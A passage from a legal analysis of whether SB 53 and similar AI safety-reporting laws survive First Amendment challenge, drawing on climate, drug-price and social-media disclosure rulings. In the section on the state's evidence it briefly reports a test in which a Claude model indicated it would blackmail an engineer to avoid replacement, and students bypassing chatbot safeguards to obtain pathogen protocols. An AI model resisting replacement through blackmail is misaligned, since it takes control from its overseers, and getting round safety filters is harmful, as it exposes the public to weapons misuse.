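The freedom to answer "none" did not save AB 587, and SB 53 offers less of it. AB 587 asked whether a company's rules defined a category and, if so, how. SB 53 asks only how. Suppose a company considers it absurd that a model could escape its developer's control. It would have to publish a framework that addresses the possibility, or publish the fact that it has no protocol for it and risk a penalty. Either way, it would have to reveal a position on a question that experts dispute, which is close to what the panel found objectionable in *X Corp.*

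SB 53's penalties meant the developer could not safely stay silent, but AB 587's penalties were not obviously milder. A single AB 587 violation penalized at the full daily rate would have exceeded SB 53's $1 million maximum after 67 days. Texas booksellers could have given up the school market and kept their other customers, but a large developer can avoid SB 53 only by giving up frontier models or falling below the revenue threshold.

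The compelled-speech objection is much stronger for some parts of a safety report than for others. A summary of test results resembles the policies that Judge Smith thought might be commercial speech, while the reasons for a threshold resemble the opinions behind a policy, which he put in a different class. SB 53 requires companies to give reasons of this kind when they justify material changes to a framework. If a company raised a threshold because it had come to think that warnings about AI were exaggerated, a truthful justification would be an opinion on a public controversy. The company could satisfy the act with a shorter and less revealing reason, such as that the old threshold had proved impractical, but only if that were true.

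Neither Ninth Circuit ruling suggests that confidential reports are exempt from the First Amendment. In *NetChoice*, California pointed out that only the Attorney General would see the assessments, but the court replied that compelled speech can violate the Constitution even when the government is the only audience. California therefore also needs to justify SB 53's requirement that developers submit confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models. The court accepted that confidentiality might reduce the burden on companies, but noted that a report does less to inform the public if it is never published. California can answer that the emergency agency receiving SB 53's summaries can use them without publishing them.

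Texas also argued that the ratings fell under an exception for speech that essential government operations require, similar to the one Justice Murphy described in *Barnette*. The Fifth Circuit noted that courts had applied the exception to tax forms, the census and sex offender registration, but the court refused to extend it to ratings that require a vendor to weigh several factors. On that reasoning, the exception would cover the date and description in an SB 53 incident report more easily than the explanation of why an incident counts as critical.

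SB 53 has no equivalent of the corrected rating, the most coercive feature of the Texas law. The Attorney General can sue a developer over a false or missing report but cannot give it a replacement conclusion to publish as its own. New York's new office could create the same problem if it returned frameworks with the risk level changed. A developer would then have a case much like *Book People*.

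Where a developer sues will also affect how much these rulings count. Federal trial judges in California must follow *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, although both were rulings on preliminary injunctions and neither concerned AI. Federal judges in New York and Illinois are under other appeals courts, so they don't have to follow any of the three decisions, though they may find them persuasive.

### How lawyers and advocates have read the rulings

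Most commentary on these cases concerns social media, children's privacy and school libraries, but parts of it bear on AI laws. Eric Goldman, a law professor who filed a brief in *NetChoice*, stressed in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024) that having the Attorney General as the only audience made no difference, a point he had made in earlier work. On that reading, every document SB 53 requires developers to send to a state agency is open to challenge.

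The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that had supported the children's act, reads the decision more narrowly. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) attributes the ruling to the requirement that companies evaluate whether their data practices might steer children toward harmful content. If that was the court's only objection, it does not cover a duty to report on weapons tests or cyberattacks. The opinion supports EPIC on this point, since the court distinguished other kinds of risk, but *X Corp.* shows that the same judges would apply strict scrutiny to a reporting duty that does not require anyone to remove anything.

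Libertarian and conservative groups have focused on the labels. The Cato Institute's *Book People v. Wong* describes a brief arguing that booksellers may adopt a rating system voluntarily, but the government may not make them apply "subjective content descriptions" based on its own standard. A developer could say the same about its voluntary safety framework. The argument works better against a required risk rating than against SB 53, which lets each company keep its own scale. *Forcing Businesses to Rate Their Own Speech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, emphasizes that the Texas law covered material that was neither obscene nor child pornography and was therefore constitutionally protected. A challenger to SB 53 would want to show that the model outputs covered by the law are protected too, which is easier for general scientific explanations than for working instructions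 to make a weapon.

Sokhansanj and Arnold distinguish between facts and interpretive judgments in AI laws, which is close to the distinction in these rulings. But their example of bias in training data resembles AB 587's categories more than a chemical weapons test does, because people disagree about what counts as bias. xAI has already made the First Amendment argument against AI disclosure requirements in its suit over California's training-data law, but so far it has not won an injunction.

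## Whether a safety report counts as commercial speech

California lost *X Corp. v. Bonta* because the Ninth Circuit decided that the platforms' reports were not commercial speech and therefore applied strict scrutiny instead of one of the two more lenient tests.

Whether a report counts as commercial speech can strongly affect whether a court lets the government require it. On November 9, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled on three climate-reporting duties that California defended with much the same reasons. The majority treated figures for companies' direct emissions and purchased energy as commercial speech and left that duty in force. It treated supply-chain emissions figures and reports on climate-related financial risk as noncommercial speech, and found both duties likely unconstitutional.

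Whether speech counts as commercial does not decide every case. In *NIFLA*, the notice for licensed clinics failed even when the Supreme Court assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied. In 2024 a federal judge in Oregon found that a drug-price law regulated commercial speech and still struck it down, although the Ninth Circuit later reversed him. Rulings about companies that had to report on their own products and operations are the best guides to how a court would classify a safety report.

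### Speech that does more than propose a sale

The clearest kind of commercial speech proposes a transaction, as when a car dealer advertises a price. A safety report offers nothing for sale, so it isn't commercial speech of that kind, but courts also include some speech related to a sale. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024), a legal blog post, quotes the *X Corp.* panel's list of such speech, which includes solicitations aimed at individuals, contract negotiations and warnings on retail products. The panel reasoned that all of these communicate the terms of an actual or possible transaction. It concluded that the platforms' reports were not commercial speech because they also expressed a view about the terms.

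When it is unclear whether speech is commercial, courts use three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a specific product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. *Bolger* concerned pamphlets on condoms and venereal disease that a condom maker wanted to mail to the public. The Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech even though they discussed public health, so discussing an issue of public concern does not by itself make a document noncommercial.

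Under SB 53, a transparency report clearly refers to a specific product, since the developer must publish one with each new frontier model, but it is not an advertisement in the usual sense. Whether the developer has an economic motive is harder to decide. Developers published system cards before any law required them, and a bank choosing a model to answer its customers' questions might well read one, which suggests a commercial reason to write them. But the *X Corp.* panel found no economic motive in the content of reports that companies wrote because the state ordered them to. The frontier AI framework fits the *Bolger* factors less well, because it describes how the company works and need not refer to any particular model.

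The *Bolger* factors come from a case about mailings that a company chose to send, and they fit compelled reports awkwardly. In two later rulings, the Ninth Circuit gave more weight to the subject of the required information.

### Drug prices in Oregon

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned a 2018 Oregon law covering prescription drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and whose price rose by a net 10 percent or more over the previous calendar year. The manufacturer must report to a state agency the drug's list price and past increases, how long it has been on the market, its sales revenue and profit, the cost of making and marketing it, and the ten highest prices paid abroad.

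The manufacturer must also report "the factors that contributed to the price increase". The agency's rule requires a narrative explaining every major financial and nonfinancial factor behind the decision to raise the price and the size of the increase. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, directed its First Amendment arguments at this requirement.

Judge Mosman, the trial judge, accepted that the reports were commercial speech. He refused to apply *Zauderer* because the law made manufacturers speak on a controversial topic and justify their side of it. Under intermediate scrutiny, he concluded that Oregon had not shown how the reports would directly advance its goals or that the law was narrow enough. He struck down the whole reporting requirement, although PhRMA had argued about only one item in it.

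The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, held that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs that people could buy. The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, so the panel did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. Judge Bea dissented in part. In his view, making a company disclose its pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech and could not survive strict scrutiny. He agreed that Oregon could require companies to report a drug's price, time on the market, revenue, past price increases and foreign prices.

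The disagreement matters for the justification that SB 53 requires when a developer changes its framework. A developer would cite *X Corp.* to argue that its reasons are opinions. The state could respond with *Stolfi*, where manufacturers had to give their reasons on a subject as heated as the price of medicine and the speech was still commercial. But price is a term of the sale that a hospital bargains over, whereas few chatbot subscribers bargain over the test score at which the developer would call a model dangerous.

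*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, an article in the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, concludes from *Stolfi* that a reporting requirement in the Ninth Circuit faces strict scrutiny only if it makes a company say something political or ideological. Most of an SB 53 report would avoid strict scrutiny under that rule. But the rule looks too simple after the climate ruling of November 2026, in which the panel applied strict scrutiny to one set of figures for a different reason. *Stolfi* also may not be final. PhRMA asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review the decision under No. 25-1018 and included the opinion in its *Petition Appendix* (2026), so anyone relying on *Stolfi* would need to check the outcome of that petition.

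### Emissions figures and climate-risk reports

*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, No. 25-5327, concerned two California laws. One of them, SB 253, requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in three categories. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions up and down its supply chain. For a bakery chain, emissions from the gas burned in its ovens are Scope 1, those from its electricity are Scope 2, and those from the diesel burned by the farmers who grow its wheat are Scope 3.

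SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure SB 53 uses. Every two years they would have to publish a report on the financial risks climate change poses to them and the measures they have taken to reduce those risks.

Business groups sued in 2024, and a trial judge refused to block either of California's climate disclosure laws in August 2025. That November the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal. The challengers then withdrew an emergency application to the U.S. Supreme Court, according to the docket history in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that Judges Nguyen, Bennett and Matsumoto heard the appeal. Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, and Bennett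 dissented in part.

The majority treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company's own operations and because they bear on investment, since high emissions may be a sign of lower returns. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's comparison of the figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The majority also pointed out that no company had to accept blame, attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. Similar requirements had troubled the D.C. Circuit in the conflict minerals case.

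Under intermediate scrutiny, the majority found that California had substantial interests in informing investors and in reducing emissions. It credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under similar mandatory reporting. It rejected the challengers' argument that the state could have covered only public companies or made its own estimates. It also rejected one of the state's reasons, preventing misleading environmental advertising. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

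AI developers probably cannot avoid the comparison on the ground that their shares do not trade publicly, since the majority accepted a duty that covers private companies too. The state would have more difficulty connecting safety results to a purchase or an investment. The legislature's findings in SB 53 refer mainly to informing policymakers and the public. California would need to add that customers and investors have reason to care whether a model can help someone build a weapon, since a single attack could expose the developer to ruinous lawsuits.

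According to WilmerHale, the majority denied the Scope 3 requirement the lower standard of review because the diffuse conduct of suppliers and customers had too weak a connection to the reporting company's own operations and capital transactions. Applying strict scrutiny, it noted that a company would have to collect the data from others or estimate it from industry averages, and that neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty. It also reasoned that the state could have encouraged voluntary reporting or produced its own estimates, and that California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. A reporting duty can therefore lose the lower standard of review even if it requires only figures and no political opinion.

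The majority objected to the content of the climate-risk reports, holding that SB 261 made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question". As Morrison Foerster describes the reasoning, a company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and then judge how climate change should shape its business model and strategy. The majority contrasted this with reporting past emissions, and saw the reports as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, given within a framework that the state prescribed. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) summarizes the required judgments as predictive, subjective and potentially ideological. The reporting requirement then failed strict scrutiny because California could have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

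Judge Bennett, who had also joined Judge Smith's opinion in *X Corp.*, would have blocked all of SB 253. He disagreed with the majority only over Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, so no judge on the panel would have let California enforce the climate-risk reporting requirement. He reasoned that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. If the full court adopted his view, a state defending safety reports would need to show a much closer link to a sale, and the argument about worried investors would help it little.

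The ruling is preliminary and could change. The panel left the trial judge to decide whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without Scope 3, even though that law contains a severability clause, as National Law Review notes. SB 53 has a similar clause, and a developer that defeated one part of it would likely face a separate argument over the rest. A petition for rehearing was due around November 23, 2026, and the Climate Litigation Database lists none.

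### Training data in *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law, is the pending case closest in subject matter to safety reports. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover, among other topics, the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information.

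xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its claims: that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, xAI argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion in early March 2026. AI Law Wiki calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, which overstates it, since a refusal to block a law before trial does not uphold it.

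On appeal, the parties have argued about whether the summaries are commercial speech. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California's Attorney General replied in July that the summaries give consumers facts that help them choose between AI models, and called this "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). This argument ties the information to a purchase without claiming that the summary proposes one. If the Ninth Circuit accepts it, California can make the same argument about safety tests, which also help customers compare models.

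Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. One of these, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech extends beyond speech that proposes a transaction and that training-data disclosures qualify. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported the state on the speech claim (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* says governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports another brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

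The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another group that filed with AI researchers, warned in its brief that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", as quoted in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training, which makes its scores misleading. Customers who read a published test result have reason to want to know that, which strengthens the case that training-data disclosures and safety reports both help people judge a product.

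The Ninth Circuit scheduled argument in the AB 2013 case for November 18, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled. A decision for California on the speech claim would be the best available precedent for the factual parts of SB 53, because it would cover facts about how a developer built its model, even though customers rarely negotiate over them. It would not settle the harder parts of SB 53, which call for predictions, because AB 2013 does not require any. If the court held that training-data summaries are not commercial speech, SB 53 would be very hard to defend, because a safety report contains more judgment than a list of data sources.

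A win for xAI on its property claim would affect safety reports less, because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which greatly weakens any similar claim against it. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit also rejected PhRMA's claim that Oregon's power to publish trade secrets in the public interest was an unconstitutional taking. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets under Oregon's law by December 2023, by PhRMA's account, and the state had never published one.

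### The parts of an SB 53 report

A court may classify different parts of a safety report differently. In *Sanchez*, the majority reached different answers for different columns of the same emissions disclosure. The table applies the rulings to each part of SB 53, and its last column is a prediction by analogy. Where the table lists "Intermediate," a court might still apply *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit avoided deciding whether *Zauderer* applied in both *Stolfi* and *Sanchez*.

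| Part of the report | Fact or forecast | Nearest precedent | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Fact that the developer adopted them; the reasons behind them are partly forecast | *Stolfi* for the state; *X Corp.* for the developer | Intermediate for the threshold; unsettled for the reasons |
| Tests run | Fact | Scope 1 and 2 emissions in *Sanchez* | Intermediate |
| Results | Fact for scores; forecast for estimated deaths or damage | Scope 1 and 2 for scores; SB 261 for estimates | Intermediate for scores; possibly strict for estimates |
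| Mitigations | Fact for safeguards in place; forecast for how well they will work | Scope 1 and 2 for the safeguards; SB 261 for the forecast | Intermediate for the description; possibly strict for the forecast |
| Third-party evaluators | Fact | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Intermediate |
| Overall risk conclusion | Forecast and judgment | SB 261's climate-risk reports | Strict, unless the court sees only a summary of work already done |

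The state's case is easiest for statements about which tests a developer ran on its own model, because those statements are either true or false.

For the entry on evaluators, SB 53 only requires a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which the developer knows because it gave them access to its model. The entry may look vulnerable under the Scope 3 ruling because it involves other organizations, but the developer does not have to gather data from strangers or guess at it. The audit report that Illinois requires is a harder case, since it consists of an outsider's judgments about the developer.

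In a typical report, a single paragraph on results and mitigations contains both facts and predictions. Suppose a developer's testers made 1,000 attempts to get past a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and 12 succeeded. "Our testers got past the filter in 1.2 percent of attempts" is a fact about the company's own operations, like a smokestack emissions reading. "We expect the filter to stop a determined attacker" is a prediction about unknown attackers. The 1.2 percent figure is evidence for the prediction, but a critic could accept the figure and reject the prediction.

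Thresholds are the hardest part to classify because a company's threshold is both a fact and a decision. "We treat a model as high risk if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known chemical weapon" accurately reports a company rule, much as terms of service do. After *X Corp.*, a required explanation of why the developer chose that threshold is harder to treat as commercial speech, because the developer would have to say how likely it thinks an attack is and how much risk it finds tolerable.

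SB 53 asks developers to describe how they set and assess thresholds, which may be possible without much of that reasoning. A developer could say that its safety team proposed the threshold, an outside expert reviewed it and the board approved it. That is a description of a procedure, and *Stolfi* supports it comfortably. The more the Attorney General pressed for an explanation of the company's beliefs, the closer the duty would come to what the court rejected in *X Corp.*

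### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment like a climate-risk report?

A developer challenging SB 53 should build its case on the climate-risk reports required by SB 261. Both laws make large companies publish an account of a future danger and of what they are doing about it. Judge Nguyen objected that SB 261 required predictions about uncertain conditions, and catastrophic risk is harder to predict than climate risk. Insurers can use decades of records on storms and floods, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems killing more than 50 people in one incident, so a developer has to judge with very little data whether such an event is "foreseeable and material."

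The developer could also argue that SB 53, like the climate-risk law in *Sanchez*, requires companies to discuss their strategy. The *Sanchez* majority objected to making companies explain how climate change should influence their business models. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. For a company whose business is releasing models, that is close to describing its strategy. The state also chose the ten topics and the definition around which the company must organize its answer. The developer's freedom to choose its own words would not help California much, because companies would have written their climate-risk reports in their own words too.

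In the Scope 3 ruling, the majority thought that a company's disclosures about its customers' emissions were too remote from its own operations to count as commercial speech. A developer could make the same argument about disclosing the risk of its customers' crimes. A model can contribute to a chemical attack only if someone outside the developer's control decides to carry one out, so an estimate of the risk depends on how many people want to cause such harm, whether they can get the materials, and whether the police would stop them.

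The state's best reply is that an SB 53 report summarizes work the developer did on its own product under its own framework. The act requires summaries of the assessments the company conducted and their results, so if the company ran only measured tests, it has to summarize only those. SB 53 does not require a developer to estimate how many people might die or how likely an attack is. OpenAI's tiers depend on what a model can do, and a company using them could complete its assessment without predicting any attacks.

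The two laws also cover risks to different parties. SB 261 covered what a changing world might do to the company, which led the company to speculate about future laws and lawsuits. SB 53 covers what the company's product might do to other people, the ordinary subject of product warnings, which the Ninth Circuit has long treated as commercial speech. A developer that reports what its model did in a laboratory is describing its product, even if only a criminal would misuse that ability. The developer also has the data in its own files, so the objection that Scope 3 figures rest on guesswork about other companies does not apply.

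The reply is weaker where the assessment reached a conclusion. If a developer's assessment ends with "we judge the remaining risk to be acceptable", California can argue that the company only has to report the fact that it made this judgment. But that argument failed for the platforms' reports in *X Corp.* The state can add that the developer chose to make the judgment, but SB 53 limits that choice by requiring the company to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk.

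Courts will therefore most likely treat different parts of a report differently. Tests, scores, safeguards in place and outside evaluators are similar enough to the emissions figures that California should win on them if the *Sanchez* majority's approach survives. Forecasts and overall conclusions are similar enough to the disclosures required by SB 261 that the state should prepare to defend that requirement under strict scrutiny. A court might avoid this split by reading SB 53 to require only a summary of findings, letting developers omit their predictions. The word "results" allows that reading, though a developer with alarming scores might prefer to add a conclusion.

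The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are harder to defend as commercial speech than anything the developer publishes. They can concern models that no customer can buy, whereas the *Stolfi* majority relied on the drugs being on the market. The investor argument from *Sanchez* does not fit either, because the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to investors. California could argue that the summaries describe the company's own operations, as Scope 1 figures do. But the *Sanchez* majority also relied on a link to capital transactions, and a document that only state officials with a need to know may read has no obvious link to any transaction.

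## Weighing the state's reasons and bringing the challenge

Once a court has chosen a test for each part of a safety report, California has to justify requiring that part and support its reasons with evidence. The legislature relied on four interests: preventing mass harm, informing officials and the public, helping people compare developers, and getting early warning of dangerous capabilities. A court would probably accept all four as at least substantial. It is harder to say whether SB 53 serves them well enough, and the answer differs between the reports developers publish and those they send to an agency.

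### The interests and the evidence for them

Much of the state's evidence comes from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied heavily on the group's June 2025 report when it analyzed SB 53, and added examples of its own.

On public safety, the committee described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that explored whether chatbots could help untrained people create a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards, identified four possible pathogens and obtained detailed protocols. The committee also cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers reversed the goal of a drug-design system, and it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. In another test, a Claude model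 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

A challenger would answer that nobody in the exercise made a pathogen, that SB 53 would not cover a specialized drug-design system, and that the blackmail test was staged. The committee itself described loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors as "more speculative risks". The draft finding in the committee's July analysis referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the legislature softened this to "concern" in the enacted version.

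Saving lives is a compelling interest, but under strict scrutiny the state must also show that the problem is real. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed at most a correlation with aggression. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a federal ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, and let the government act on an informed prediction of harm. California would rely on *Holder*, since waiting for proof of the danger could mean waiting for a mass-casualty attack. But the Court was deferring to Congress and the State Department on national security and foreign affairs, and a state legislature has a weaker claim to that deference.

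The state's interest in informing officials and the public rests mainly on historical examples. The working group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and to energy companies whose internal simulations had predicted serious harms. In both industries, the companies knew far more than outsiders. The comparison is imperfect because the largest AI developers were already publishing system cards before SB 53. This makes the disclosure duty less burdensome but also makes it look less necessary.

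The committee wrote that model cards vary so much in detail that they can create "the false impression" that some models are safer than others. This reason is the closest to *Zauderer*'s original purpose of preventing deception. But the committee gave no example of a misled customer, and the *Sanchez* majority rejected a similar reason for the climate laws because the record did not support it.

To support the state's interest in early warning, the July analysis quoted two system cards. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an internal alert threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats. The committee reasoned that outside experts could check such claims by testing models against the same thresholds. Its July amendments would have required developers to tell the Attorney General whenever a model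 first crossed one of their own thresholds, but the final act dropped that duty.

| Interest | Weight a court would probably give it | Duty that serves it best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing mass harm | Compelling | Incident reports; following the framework | No direct evidence that reporting makes developers safer |
| Informing officials and the public | Substantial | Framework; transparency report | Large developers already published much of this |
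| Comparing developers | Substantial, if the state can show real confusion | Transparency report | Each developer still chooses its own tests and thresholds |
| Early warning | Substantial, perhaps compelling | Internal-use summaries | No duty to report that a model has crossed a threshold |

### What a uniform definition adds

Suppose three developers each write, in the same words, that they found no catastrophic risk. One uses the term for events that kill thousands, another for events that kill more than 100, and the third for "devastating" harm, with no number. If each had a model that could help someone kill 150 people with a chemical weapon, the first developer's statement would be true by its own definition, the second's false, and the third's impossible to judge.

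SB 53's definition brings that attack within all three companies' frameworks if the risk is foreseeable and material. It also stops a developer from excluding a risk by changing its own definition. A company that raised its threshold from 100 deaths to 1,000 shortly before a release could change how it described the result but would still have to summarize the assessment.

The definition does not make the results comparable. One developer might report how many times testers got past a filter, and another might report only that experts considered its safeguards adequate. The July version would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", explain how reproducible their assessments were, and say why their information led to the stated results. The legislature gave up some comparability when it removed those requirements. Removing them weakens the state's argument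 from comparison, but it also weakens the objection that California dictates what developers say.

A definition also answers an objection the industry raised. In July 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called "catastrophic risk" vague and overreaching. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the bill's definitions vague and contradictory, and asked legislators to unify the terms and focus them on risks unique to advanced AI. Legislators can hardly resolve a complaint about vagueness without choosing a meaning. An industry group that asked for a clearer state definition would find it awkward to argue later that any state definition is a compelled opinion, although a developer that had not joined the request could still make that argument.

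These benefits justify using the definition to decide what a public report must cover, but not making developers print the state's term. If each of the three companies had to publish "catastrophic risk: none found", readers would again see identical sentences, and most would not know the threshold. To compare reports, readers need them to cover the same risks, which the definition ensures without any required phrase.

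The term itself is easier to justify in reports to an agency. Staff at the Office of Emergency Services need a consistent way to sort the filings, and they know the term's statutory meaning, so it will not frighten or mislead them. But those reports are also the hardest to defend as commercial speech.

Under the act's reporting scheme, the agency's yearly report on incidents, due from January 2027, must be anonymized and aggregated, so a customer could not use it to learn about a particular developer's model. A developer could still argue that confidential reports make the public ones unnecessary, but that would be a good argument only if early warning were the state's only interest.

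### The duty under each test

SB 53 should pass *Zauderer* where that test applies. The factual parts of a transparency report are reasonably related to informing the public, and the developer can put them in a system card it already publishes. The industry's best argument on burden is that a company could be fined up to $1 million for what the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called "a possible paperwork error". The July amendments would have given a developer 30 days to correct a minor first violation, but the September bill dropped that grace period. However, the size of the fine depends on the violation's severity.

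Under intermediate scrutiny, much depends on how the court describes the state's interest. A published report directly advances an interest in informing the public, but if the interest is preventing deaths, the state needs evidence that disclosure changes what developers do. In *Sanchez*, California had studies linking mandatory reporting to lower emissions. Its record on AI has no similar evidence, because the tobacco and energy examples show the harm caused by concealment, not the effect of a reporting law.

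Anthropic's letter supporting the bill comes closest to filling that gap. Anthropic predicted that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The prediction carries some weight because the company was accepting regulation of itself. But it already published most of what the bill required, so it also stood to gain if its rivals had to do the same.

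A challenger could also argue under intermediate scrutiny that the law leaves out too many dangerous models. Only companies with revenue above $500 million must publish risk summaries, yet a smaller company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. The state's own working group cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. In *NIFLA*, California's notice requirement failed partly because it left out many similar clinics. The state can reply that reporting costs weigh more on small companies and that smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a state need not address every aspect of a problem at once, even under strict scrutiny.

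Any duty to publish forecasts or an overall judgment of risk would probably fail strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that voluntary reporting, incentives or its own testing would not work, and the committee analyses contain little evidence of that. The incident reports have a better chance of being upheld, apart from the explanation of why an incident qualifies. They are confidential, they concern an event that has already happened, and officials cannot respond to a danger they do not know about.

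### What the bill analyses say about the First Amendment

Neither the committee's own comments in July nor its September analysis mentions the First Amendment. One reason may be the order in which legislators wrote the bill. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed in April 2025 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The 12–0 Assembly committee vote on July 1, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), was the Judiciary Committee's. Legislators added the publication duties on July 8, after both judiciary committees had approved the bill.

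Legislators were aware of the issue when they considered other bills. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI online safety bills amid free speech concerns* quotes a committee analysis that called *X Corp. v. Bonta* "particularly instructive" and explained why the court had applied strict scrutiny. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 56* analyzes a bill requiring warning labels on social media and lists the right to free speech as existing law that the bill would affect.

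The silence does not make SB 53 unconstitutional, because courts judge the statute, not the quality of the debate. But it leaves the state's lawyers without findings on why less intrusive measures would fail or how customers use safety reports. They can offer evidence in court, though under strict scrutiny judges are wary of reasons a state first gives after someone sues. The industry did not press the point either. Chamber of Progress complained of "forced transparency", but its concern was trade secrets and security.

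### Who can sue, and when

A developer does not have to break the law before challenging it. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a plaintiff can sue if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and it faces a credible threat of enforcement. A large frontier developer that wants to leave risk summaries out of its next report should meet that standard easily. The threat is credible because the state planned for enforcement. According to the Assembly floor analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year.

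Sovereign immunity generally bars a federal suit against the state itself, so the developer would sue the Attorney General, as xAI did over the training-data law. A smaller frontier developer would have more difficulty suing because it does not have to publish risk summaries and is not subject to the act's civil penalties. A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue, the case relates to the association's purpose, and the court does not need each member to take part. The association could have trouble meeting the last condition if its claim depends on the conclusions of each company's assessment.

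To get a preliminary injunction, a challenger must show that it will suffer irreparable harm while it waits for a judgment. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a company that had already published several reports would struggle to explain why it needed urgent relief from publishing the next one. In New York and Illinois, a developer can still sue before the laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

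No one appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 yet. Developers may see little to gain from fighting laws that mostly require what they already do, or they may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company challenging AB 2013, now named SpaceXAI, wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. The trial judge applied an intermediate standard, and California is asking for a more lenient one. A broad ruling for the company could threaten all three safety-report laws, even though none is before the court.

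The two people who raise that alarm in the article side with California. One is a lawyer whose organization filed a brief against SpaceXAI, and the other speaks for a group that signed it. Both think the company will probably lose. They also warn, more practically, that even the intermediate standard would give companies a stronger basis for suing, and that disclosure laws could be repeatedly suspended and restored as companies seek injunctions, while models become more powerful.

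### Challenging the whole statute after *Moody*

A developer can ask a court to stop the state from applying SB 53 to that developer's reports, or it can bring a facial challenge, which asks the court to hold a law or provision invalid for everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on how social media platforms moderate posts. The justices set aside both appeals court rulings because neither court had considered the laws' full scope.

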